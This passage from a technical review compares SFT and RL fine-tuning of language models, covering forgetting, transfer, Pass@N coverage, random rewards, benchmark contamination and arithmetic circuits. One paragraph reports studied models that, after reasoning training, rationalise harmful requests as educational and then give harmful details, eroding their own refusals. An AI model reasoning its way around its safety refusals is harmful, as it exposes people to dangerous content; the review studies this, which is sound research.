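where the reward $r(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. SFT on this ideal model's answers minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, which penalises a model for leaving out anything the ideal model does. RL minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which lets a model concentrate on one part of what the ideal model does. RL would therefore seem more likely to abandon old abilities.

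Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve that had to move from the old position to the new one, RL forgot more than SFT. By the time the model had largely learned the new task, its overlap with the old curve had fallen by 0.70 with RL and 0.64 with SFT. When the model had a separate curve for each, the overlap fell by 0.12 with SFT, while RL moved the new curve and left the old one nearly intact. A language model has many separate abilities, so it is probably closer to the second case, although two bell curves represent it only very roughly.

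The penalty itself contributed little. RL without it gave a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except when Llama models trained on following instructions.

### Short training runs can mislead

These SFT results mostly come from one or two epochs of training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that this can be too short to judge whether skills transfer. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, using only solutions with the right final answer. After one epoch, the model had improved a lot in mathematics but little in science and programming, and its IFEval score had fallen. Huan and colleagues' experiment had similar results.

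Ren and colleagues then trained the model for eight epochs and tested it along the way. Scores on several tests outside mathematics dipped early on, recovered, and ended above those of the base model. Responses grew much longer as scores fell, then got shorter as scores recovered. When responses were longest, the model often tried one unproductive approach after another. Later, its correct responses contained more checking, and it reached higher accuracy with less text. The researchers conclude that a model copies the length of the example solutions before it learns to use the methods in them.

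Repetition helped more than variety in this experiment. With the same batch size and number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 problems gave 46.8%. The base model scored 44.1%. Eight passes through all 20,000, with larger batches, did best at 63.3%. The dip and recovery also appeared in IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base and in runs with a constant update size. But training can go on too long. With 16 epochs and large updates throughout, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics.

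Short training can't explain all of Huan and colleagues' results. Their SFT model with long solutions scored 2.3% on HaluEval, while a model that Ren and colleagues trained from the same base scored 75.2% after a single pass through its data. The difference more likely comes from how the two teams collected and graded the answers.

### What the example solutions contain

The content of the solutions had an even larger effect. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on each of four datasets of about 20,000 examples, using SFT with the same settings. Three datasets paired the same mathematics problems with different solutions: Qwen3-32B's long solutions, only the final write-ups from those solutions, and short human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection. The fourth contained long solutions to Countdown puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent.

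| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long solutions | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, final write-up only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
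| Countdown, long solutions | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

With the same problems and the same training method, the LiveCodeBench score rose by 17.6 points in one case and fell by 17.1 in another. Either SFT or RL can therefore do better in a comparison, depending on the solutions used for SFT.

Ren and colleagues attribute the poor results with NuminaMath to quality, since many of its solutions skip steps. Another possible reason is that Qwen3-32B's write-ups probably resemble what a smaller Qwen3 model would produce anyway, so training on them may change the model less. However, InternLM2.5-20B, a model from another developer, also did worse when trained on NuminaMath than on the write-ups, so this similarity is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

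The most striking case of transfer came from Countdown puzzles, which need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Practice on them raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 13.7 points and on GPQA-Diamond by 8.9, or about 18 of its 198 questions. The base model was already well above chance on both, so better formatting alone probably doesn't explain the gains. Ren and colleagues think the model learned a general procedure from the solutions: try something, check it, and go back if it fails. Training on programming problems with long solutions also transferred well, and the resulting model scored 60.3% on AIME 2024.

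These experiments don't fully separate the effect of that procedure from the effect of writing at length before answering, because all the long solutions do both. Outside mathematics, the Countdown gains were also much smaller in Qwen3-8B-Base, at 1.9 points on GPQA-Diamond and 1.4 on MMLU-Pro. The IFEval score fell by two to three points in both models.

Weaker models benefited less from training on the same long mathematics solutions. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters recovered from the dip but gained less than the 14-billion model. The 1.7-billion model improved little or got worse on every test, though it was still writing long responses when training ended. It had apparently learned to sound thorough without solving more problems, which suggests that length alone doesn't produce the gains.

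Factors other than size matter too. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than any of these models but starts from a lower level, and training on Countdown raised its MATH-500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%. Its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 20.9% to 25.3%, about what guessing would give.

Training on long mathematics solutions also made the models less safe. Ren and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B harmful requests before and after this training, and all three complied much more often afterward. Training on the final write-ups alone had a much smaller effect, so the mathematics itself wasn't the main cause.

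The base models had often refused in a sentence or two. After training, a model would begin with a warning, give a reason to help (for example, that the request was educational) and then provide the harmful details. A simple text search found this kind of self-justification in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training on the write-ups and 67.3% after training on long solutions. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals. If so, a habit that is useful for solving hard problems also transfers to harmful requests.

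### How many solutions, and where they come from

RL also tends to use more data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), RL sampled eight answers to each of about 17,000 mathematics problems. A typical SFT dataset has one solution per problem, so RL trains on much more text even when the problems are the same.

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics. With one correct solution per problem, SFT did worse than RL. SFT did better with solutions from the RL-trained copy of the model than with solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and best with a mixture of both sets of solutions. This fits the idea that training should stay close to what the model would write, with some variety.

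However, the averages are quite different without two tests that were probably misgraded. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on a variant called MMLU-Pro+. Guessing would get about 10% right on MMLU-Pro, so the grading program probably couldn't find most of the model's answers.

| Training | Average of all twelve tests | Average without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
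|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, solutions from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, solutions from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |

On the other ten tests, the best mixture was within 0.3 points of RL even with one solution per problem, and the gap for Qwen3-14B's solutions shrank from 8.9 points to 3.0. RL's improvement is also uncertain. About four-fifths of its ten-point average gain came from MMLU-Pro, ACPBench and a set of puzzles called BIG-Bench Hard, on which the base model had scored 9.2%, 23.3% and 10.9%. Scores that low suggest that the base model had trouble with the answer format too.

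Next, Hou and colleagues ran SFT on as many answers as RL had sampled, about 138,000. They included wrong answers, which made up more than two-thirds of the total, because RL learns from those too. When the answers came from the RL-trained model, SFT averaged 43.7 on the twelve tests, almost the same as RL's 43.8. When 10% of the answers came from Qwen3-14B, SFT averaged 44.4. That lead over RL may be due to chance, since it is about one standard error and the researchers didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. In a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. The results support the claim that SFT can match RL here, but not that it does better.

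Qwen3-32B rated the reasoning as entirely or mostly correct in 91% of a sample of the wrong answers used for training, and replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with correct ones didn't raise the average. The source of the answers mattered much more. With the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT averaged only 36.7. The version of SFT that matched RL therefore depended on a model already trained with RL.

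Hou and colleagues think that more answers help because they include rare ways of solving a problem. When they tested this by leaving rare methods out of the training data, the number of MMLU-Pro questions that the model got right with a rare method fell from 108 to 40. That drop is roughly half a point on the whole test, so rare methods may help, but they seem to explain only a small part of the improvement.

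Hou and colleagues also found that, with the amount of computation held constant, one epoch on all the answers gave higher scores than several epochs on fewer answers. Ren and colleagues found the opposite, but they varied the number of problems, while Hou and colleagues varied the number of answers per problem. The two teams also used different solutions. Hou and colleagues used answers from an RL-trained copy of the model, which are close to what the model already writes, so one pass may be enough to learn from them. Ren and colleagues used long solutions from Qwen3-32B, which are less like the model's own writing and may take several passes.

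### Does LoRA protect other abilities?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compares LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights, with full fine-tuning, which changes all of them. The study trained Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics. Full fine-tuning usually reached higher scores in those subjects, while LoRA kept more of the models' accuracy on common-sense and science questions.

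LoRA doesn't always learn less than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) found that it matched full fine-tuning in SFT on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as they added it to all the model's layers. In RL, it matched full fine-tuning even when the added matrices were only one number wide, which means training about 8,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. They attribute this to how little the model learns from each attempt in RL. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, while an example solution in SFT provides a correct next token at every position. By this reasoning, LoRA's limited capacity probably doesn't explain why Abbood and colleagues, who used LoRA with RL, found so little transfer between sets of date questions.

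Frozen weights don't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities, because the added matrices can still change its answers completely. In the digit experiments, the change in the answers predicted forgetting much better than the size of the change in the weights. The merged LoRA modules halved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on word problems even though all of its original weights were still in place.

### What the method itself explains

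RL and SFT can be formally very similar. If an RL method gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, its training step is the same as an SFT step on the correct answers the model has just produced. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained this way forgot roughly as little as models trained with full RL. They also used SFT to train a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, and it showed the same balance of learning and forgetting as models trained with RL.

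Ren and colleagues compared SFT and RL directly on Qwen3-14B, using the same problems, batch size, response limit and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, both mathematical and non-mathematical, while results for other abilities were mixed. These results don't show that SFT is the better method, because the SFT model learned from a model more than twice its size, while the RL model had only its own attempts and the final answers. The researchers also didn't match total computation.

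When the data, training length and base model are the same, there is little sign that choosing SFT or RL has a large effect of its own on transfer. RL trains the model on answers it has just written, which suit it, so forgetting is less likely without any special effort and no stronger model is needed. SFT requires someone to find or generate suitable solutions, but it can teach from problems the model never solves by itself, where RL has nothing to reward. Even then, the model has to be able to learn from the solutions, and Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version gained almost nothing from 20,000 correct ones.

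## Does training add a skill or bring out one the model already had?

RL mostly makes language models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Some models also begin to solve problems they had failed in more than a thousand attempts. This doesn't prove that training taught them a new skill, because a method can be too rare to show up in that many attempts. The question is hardest to settle for the Qwen models, the source of much of the evidence on transfer, because their pretraining data appears to have included some standard test questions.

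### What repeated attempts reveal

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a test that allows one attempt will usually miss it. Researchers therefore also sample many answers and count the problems that the model gets right at least once. They call this measure Pass@N, where $N$ is the number of attempts, and they call the share of problems solved this way the model's coverage. If a test has $m$ problems and the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ in each attempt, then

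$$\text{Pass@}N = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 50.0% |
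| 1,000 | 100.0% | 50.0% |

Training nearly doubled Pass@1 and halved Pass@1000. The trained model is better for a user who asks once, but the original does better with five or more attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using several model families and training algorithms. The RL models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the RL models used. Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL models' reasoning comes from the base model and can't go beyond it, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can add something new. Other researchers have reported that RL does increase the share of problems a model solves at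 least once in many attempts. Liu and colleagues (2025), for example, found that this share grew when RL went on for longer.

### One training set, two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from GURU's, measured both transfer and coverage in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' study. The table shows some of the changes, in percentage points.

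| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| MC-TACO | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| ToolUse (calling outside programs) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| CoQA | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| IFEval | −6.6 | −1.2 |

On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell, though a few of those changes were under a point. The training data alone therefore doesn't determine what transfers. However, the models differed in their earlier training as well as their developer. Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been through instruction training and barely improved in mathematics, so it had little improvement to transfer. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pretrained and had more to gain from learning how to present an answer.

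Test settings also affect scores. Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 54.3% on ACPBench in this study and 10.7% in Huan and colleagues' study.

Format may again explain some of the losses. In one ToolUse problem, the base Qwen model correctly made a single tool call to look up facts about axolotls. The trained model made the same call, then generated a made-up continuation of the exchange and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. It still chose the right tool but no longer stopped after the first call.

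### When coverage rises and falls

Cheng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 answers to each problem in six tests. The table shows percentage accuracy on five of them before and after RL on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen, Pass@1 | Qwen, Pass@1024 | Gemma, Pass@1 | Gemma, Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
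| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

In five of the six mathematics comparisons, Pass@1 rose and coverage fell, as expected from Yue and colleagues' result. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets, coverage rose in both models.

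The drops in mathematics scores are weak evidence that the models lost any ability. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 came from two questions. The base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Qwen's gain on AIME 2025 also came from two questions, one of which the trained model solved 24 times and the other once. Neither change is statistically significant. A model that fails a question 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3% on it.

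Lucky guesses are another problem. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would find the right one for about 64% of the questions within 1,024 attempts. On GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, random guessing would reach 99% within 16 attempts. Qwen's base model reached 91% and the trained model 84%, but the base model's wider coverage may only mean that its answers varied more. Cheng and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2026), who found that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model has the wider coverage.

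The BoxNet results are harder to attribute to luck, because a plan succeeds only if it delivers every box. Gemma solved one puzzle in none of 1,024 attempts before training and in 749 afterwards. In one comparison, both models wrote plans in the right format, but the base model delivered one of three boxes, while the trained model delivered all three and made a required detour with the blue one. Training on mathematics made the model good at a planning problem it had almost never solved, although it may already have been able to solve it at a rate too low to measure.

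RL can also remove an ability that the base model used often. In a second version of the Qwen experiment, the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to the training set. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs of up to 100,000 numbers. Comparing every pair would take about five billion steps, but a program that sorts the numbers first needs far fewer. The base model solved this problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training, it never solved it, because all its programs were too slow. This loss doesn't show in the average score, since the model's Pass@1 on CodeContests as a whole rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

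### Did the trained model use new strategies?

Scores alone don't show whether a model solves problems in a new way. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared Qwen's strategies before and after RL on mathematics, using 240 questions and 16 answers per question from each version. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the main strategy in each answer and grouped answers that used the same strategy. For example, it counted algebra and exhaustive search as different strategies, but treated the same algebra in different notation as one strategy.

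The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. However, 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers (12.7%) used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. One programming problem was to find places where two patterns occur close together. All 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions. After training, 11 of 16 answers used binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to search.

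The base model may still have had some of the strategies used in that eighth of the answers, because 16 answers are too few to reliably show rare strategies. If the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 answers will use it, and at 1% the chance is 85%. A second batch of 16 base answers would also contain some strategies missing from the first. The base model could already use binary search, as it did in half of its answers to another problem in the study, so training probably changed when the model used the method rather than teaching it.

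### How changing preferences can help or harm

Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical theory of these results in which RL never adds a strategy. In their theory, a language model picks a strategy from a fixed list and then uses it to produce an answer. RL makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely, and the change carries over to other problems that the network represents similarly.

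Suppose a model facing a new kind of problem tries every case 60% of the time, looks for a formula 30% of the time, and works backwards from the goal 10% of the time. The training problems are too large for trying every case, but the other two strategies always work on them. After enough training, the model stops trying every case. The other two strategies keep their original ratio of three to one, so the model looks for a formula 75% of the time and works backwards 25% of the time.

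Whether this helps depends on what the new problem requires. The table assumes that a suitable strategy always gives the right answer.

| What works on the new problem | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Only a formula | 30% | 75% |
| Trying every case or working backwards | 70% | 25% |
| Only trying every case | 60% | 0% |

If $S$ is the set of strategies that training favours for this problem, and $V$ is the set that works on it, the success rate after training is

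$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap V)}{\pi_0(S)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy in the set. In the second row, working backwards is the only strategy in both sets, so the rate is 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1) = 25%.

To find $S$, the theory gives each strategy a score. Each training problem that the strategy solves raises the score, and problems whose internal representations are more like the new problem's raise it more. Only the strategies with the highest score survive. In the example, the formula and working backwards tie for the highest score. If working backwards had failed on one of the relevant training problems, only the formula would have survived, and success in the second row would have fallen to zero.

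These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that training continues until the model stops changing, with a penalty for moving away from the base model that shrinks towards zero. They also assume that the network's internal representations stay fixed, that the representations of different training problems don't overlap, and that the network can learn every training problem. Finally, they assume that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new problem, but in practice a model that trains on mathematics may get better at algebra as well as choosing it more often.

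The most important assumption here is that the list of strategies is fixed. The theory shows that changing preferences among those strategies is enough to produce gains, losses and shifts in coverage. It can't show that RL never creates a new strategy, because it assumes this from the start.

Wider coverage, meaning more problems solved within a set number of attempts, is poor evidence of a new skill. Suppose only one strategy solves a problem, and the base model uses it once in 10,000 attempts. Its chance of solving the problem within 1,000 attempts is about 10%. If training raises the rate to once in 100, success within 1,000 attempts is almost certain, even though the base model already used the strategy occasionally.

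According to the same theory, SFT keeps only the strategies in the example solutions, even if others would have worked equally well. When the researchers trained both models on Qwen3-32B's mathematics solutions, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen on ten, which fits the theory. But both models scored exactly 0% on HaluEval after this training, which again suggests a format problem.

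### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

If RL mainly brings out existing abilities, it might work even when the reward doesn't depend on the right answer. Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

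In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and also got higher scores by rewarding Qwen for agreeing with common wrong answers. They describe how random rewards can strengthen whatever a model already tends to write. GRPO uses clipping, which discourages any token's probability from changing by more than a set proportion in one update, in this case 20%. For a token with a probability of 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, so random pushes up and down largely cancel. For a token at 85%, the limits are 68% and 102%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the upper limit never applies, and on balance the token becomes more likely.

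Researchers disagree about what random rewards strengthen in Qwen. Shao and colleagues think it is the model's habit of reasoning in computer code, while Wu and colleagues think it is the recall of memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that stronger models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers that are rewarded by chance. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

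Part of Qwen's improvement may have come from overcoming the effects of an unsuitable prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the base model did much worse on MATH-500 when they put questions in the official chat template, a fixed conversation layout that the model had not learned in pretraining. Much of the apparent gain from RL only brought the model back to the accuracy it already had without the template.

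### Can the model finish the question?

To test for contamination, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each test question and asked them to continue. A model that reproduces the rest word for word was very probably trained on that question. The table shows how often each model did so.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
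| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. When the general Qwen2.5-7B model received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it correctly completed the question, which asks for how many $n$ the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and gave the right answer, 7.

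Qwen's ability to complete test questions is strong evidence that its pretraining data contained many of them. It doesn't show how the model answers them, since a model can recognise a question and still work through the solution. If a model can't complete a question, the test may still be contaminated, because the training data may have included the same problem in other words.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that the Qwen2.5-Math developers also acknowledge possible contamination, because MATH's training and test problems are so similar. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3. Gains on MATH-500 in experiments with Qwen may therefore partly reflect how well training helps the model recall solutions it had memorised.

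### Arithmetic that nobody had published

Wu and colleagues then built RandomCalculation, a generator of new arithmetic problems with one to 20 steps. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. A five-step example is

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.00037.$$

Models rarely get every decimal place right, so the researchers gave partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and the correct answer $b$, the reward is

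$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200 and the model gives 200.4, it loses 0.2 for the absolute error and 0.001 for the relative error, which leaves a reward of 0.799.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, in a separate run, on 700 ten-step problems, then tested it on 300 others of each length. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded on the longer problems. When they inverted the reward so that better answers earned less, performance quickly collapsed.

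The results show that random rewards don't improve Qwen at every kind of mathematics. They are weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains on MATH-500, because the two tests also require different skills. RandomCalculation requires long decimal calculations, while many MATH-500 problems require choosing a method. If random rewards strengthen a useful habit, such as writing solutions in code, that habit might help with competition problems but not much with long decimal calculations.

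With correct rewards, Qwen also did better than the best of 16 answers that the untrained model gave to each problem. Wu and colleagues take this as progress beyond the base model's limits and suggest that Qwen learned to apply its single-step arithmetic over several steps. That would be another case of RL teaching a model to combine skills, but 16 attempts are too few to establish what the base model can't do. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not beat its own best of 16, even with correct rewards.

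### Tracing remembered answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with wrong or otherwise uninformative rewards to find the source of its gains. As training went on, the model assigned higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 questions but lower probability to the text as a whole. Llama assigned lower probability to both. These results fit the idea that training strengthened a link in Qwen between particular questions and stored answers while making it worse at predicting text in general.

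The researchers then treated questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. They copied internal values from the trained model into the original one, measured the effect on accuracy, and traced the newly correct answers to a circuit in the middle of the network. In their account, layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer, and later layers adapt the signal so that the model outputs it.

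To test this, they restored the original weights in parts of layers 18 to 20 and left the rest of the trained model unchanged. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the leaked MATH-500 questions and from 88% to 72% on leaked questions from MinervaMath, another set of mathematics problems. It stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench, a newer test. These layers therefore matter for the gains on the two older tests.

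The circuit's function is less certain. A question can move from wrong to right because the model remembered the answer, formatted its response better, or reasoned more carefully. The original model also scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions in this experiment, although the researchers had chosen questions it got wrong, so it could evidently answer most of them under some conditions. Training raised that score by 20 points, and resetting the layers removed 12 of those points.

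Yan and colleagues also built a detector that weakens selected neurons in layer 19 only when a question looks leaked. It flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The detector flagged no AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench questions, so scores there stayed the same. Some of the gains therefore depend on these neurons, but the model still answered 109 of the 128 correctly. Those answers may depend on memory stored elsewhere in the network or on something other than memory.

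On LiveMathBench, where memorisation is unlikely, the trained model still improved slightly. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers suggest that training brought out abilities the model already had, for example by making its solutions more orderly.

### Random rewards as a test of existing ability

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose using this effect as a measuring tool. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so if a model still improves on average, the improvement must come from what the model had already learned and what the prompts contained. They use "reachability" to mean how far a model can improve from its current state under specified training conditions.

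They tested OLMo-2 7B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training, on newly generated problems in the style of GSM8K:

- Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, 500 steps of RL had almost no effect. The average gain was 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
- At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%. Random rewards raised it by 4.3.
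- In the next stage, when the developers had switched to a smaller set of selected data for five billion tokens, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a starting score of 13.5%.

RL can therefore improve models with the same low score by very different amounts. Two of the copies scored 3.5% before RL, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

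Memorised test answers can't fully explain gains on newly generated problems. But the selected data included task-focused material, so the model may have practised similar problems before. Mao and colleagues tested whether later copies of the model gained more simply because they produced better answers to learn from. They trained a copy from the end of pretraining and one from the next stage on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later copy, that copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. This counts against the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, because both copies were trained on the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance.

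In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on the last line. In one run with random rewards, the model's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23%. The model can't have learned to solve problems from meaningless questions, so the gain had to come from something it could already do. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may simply come from a more reliable way of producing answers.

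The method is still erratic. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs, and across twelve copies from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Many of the highest scores come from the best of several runs. Choosing the best run requires the correct answers, which the method is meant to exclude, so average gains are safer evidence than maximum gains.

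If random rewards don't improve a model's performance, the model may still have the ability, because random rewards are an inefficient way to bring it out. For the same reason, the gap between 79.5 and 4.3 points at the end of pretraining doesn't measure how much the model learned from correct rewards. Correct rewards may have taught it new arithmetic, or may have been much better at bringing out arithmetic it already knew.

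## Do right answers come from a general procedure inside the model?

When language models add small numbers in one step, they seem to combine an estimate of the answer's size with separate information about its digits, instead of adding column by column as people do on paper. Parts of this mechanism also operate in word problems, code and tables. Researchers still disagree about whether the mechanism is a general procedure, partly because finding where an answer appears inside a model is easier than finding how the model calculated it.

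### Three ways to look inside

A Transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, about 30 in many of the models below. After every layer, each token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) updates each token's state separately. An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the hidden state and adds a fixed list of numbers to that state, scaled by the strength of the response. For the prompt "36 + 59 =", the model computes its answer from the final hidden state of the last token, the equals sign.

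Researchers mainly use three methods to find out how a model gets 95:

- Probing: they train a simple classifier to predict the answers to many sums from the hidden states after one layer. If it also predicts 95 for 36 + 59, a sum it did not train on, the answer is present at that layer, although the model may not use it.
- Ablation: they switch off some neurons, or fix them at their average values, and run 36 + 59 again. If the model stops answering 95, that answer depends on those neurons.
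- Activation patching: they run the model on 21 + 17 and copy some of its internal values into the same place in a run on 36 + 59. If the answer moves from 95 towards 38, those values carry information that affects the answer.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic neither with an algorithm nor from memory. The researchers studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3 8B. Each prompt had one operation, and each number was a single token, as in 226 − 68 = 158.

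Patching showed that a few attention components copy the numbers and the operator to the last token. MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. To measure how much this circuit explains, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values and calculated its faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{nothing})}{NL(\text{whole model}) - NL(\text{nothing})}.$$

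$NL$ is the score the model gives the correct answer, divided by the highest score it gives any token. The circuit averaged 0.96 across the four operations. Nikankin and colleagues describe this as 96% of the model's performance, but it doesn't mean the circuit gets 96% of problems right. If the correct answer scores 18 and the top-scoring token is a wrong answer at 20, the circuit gets the problem wrong, but $NL$ is still 0.9.

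Each operation needed about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, for high faithfulness. The researchers compared the problems that activated each neuron with a list of simple rules, which they call heuristics, and matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one heuristic. Some neurons respond to a range, such as subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder, such as when the first number is even, to a pattern of digits, or to two identical numbers.

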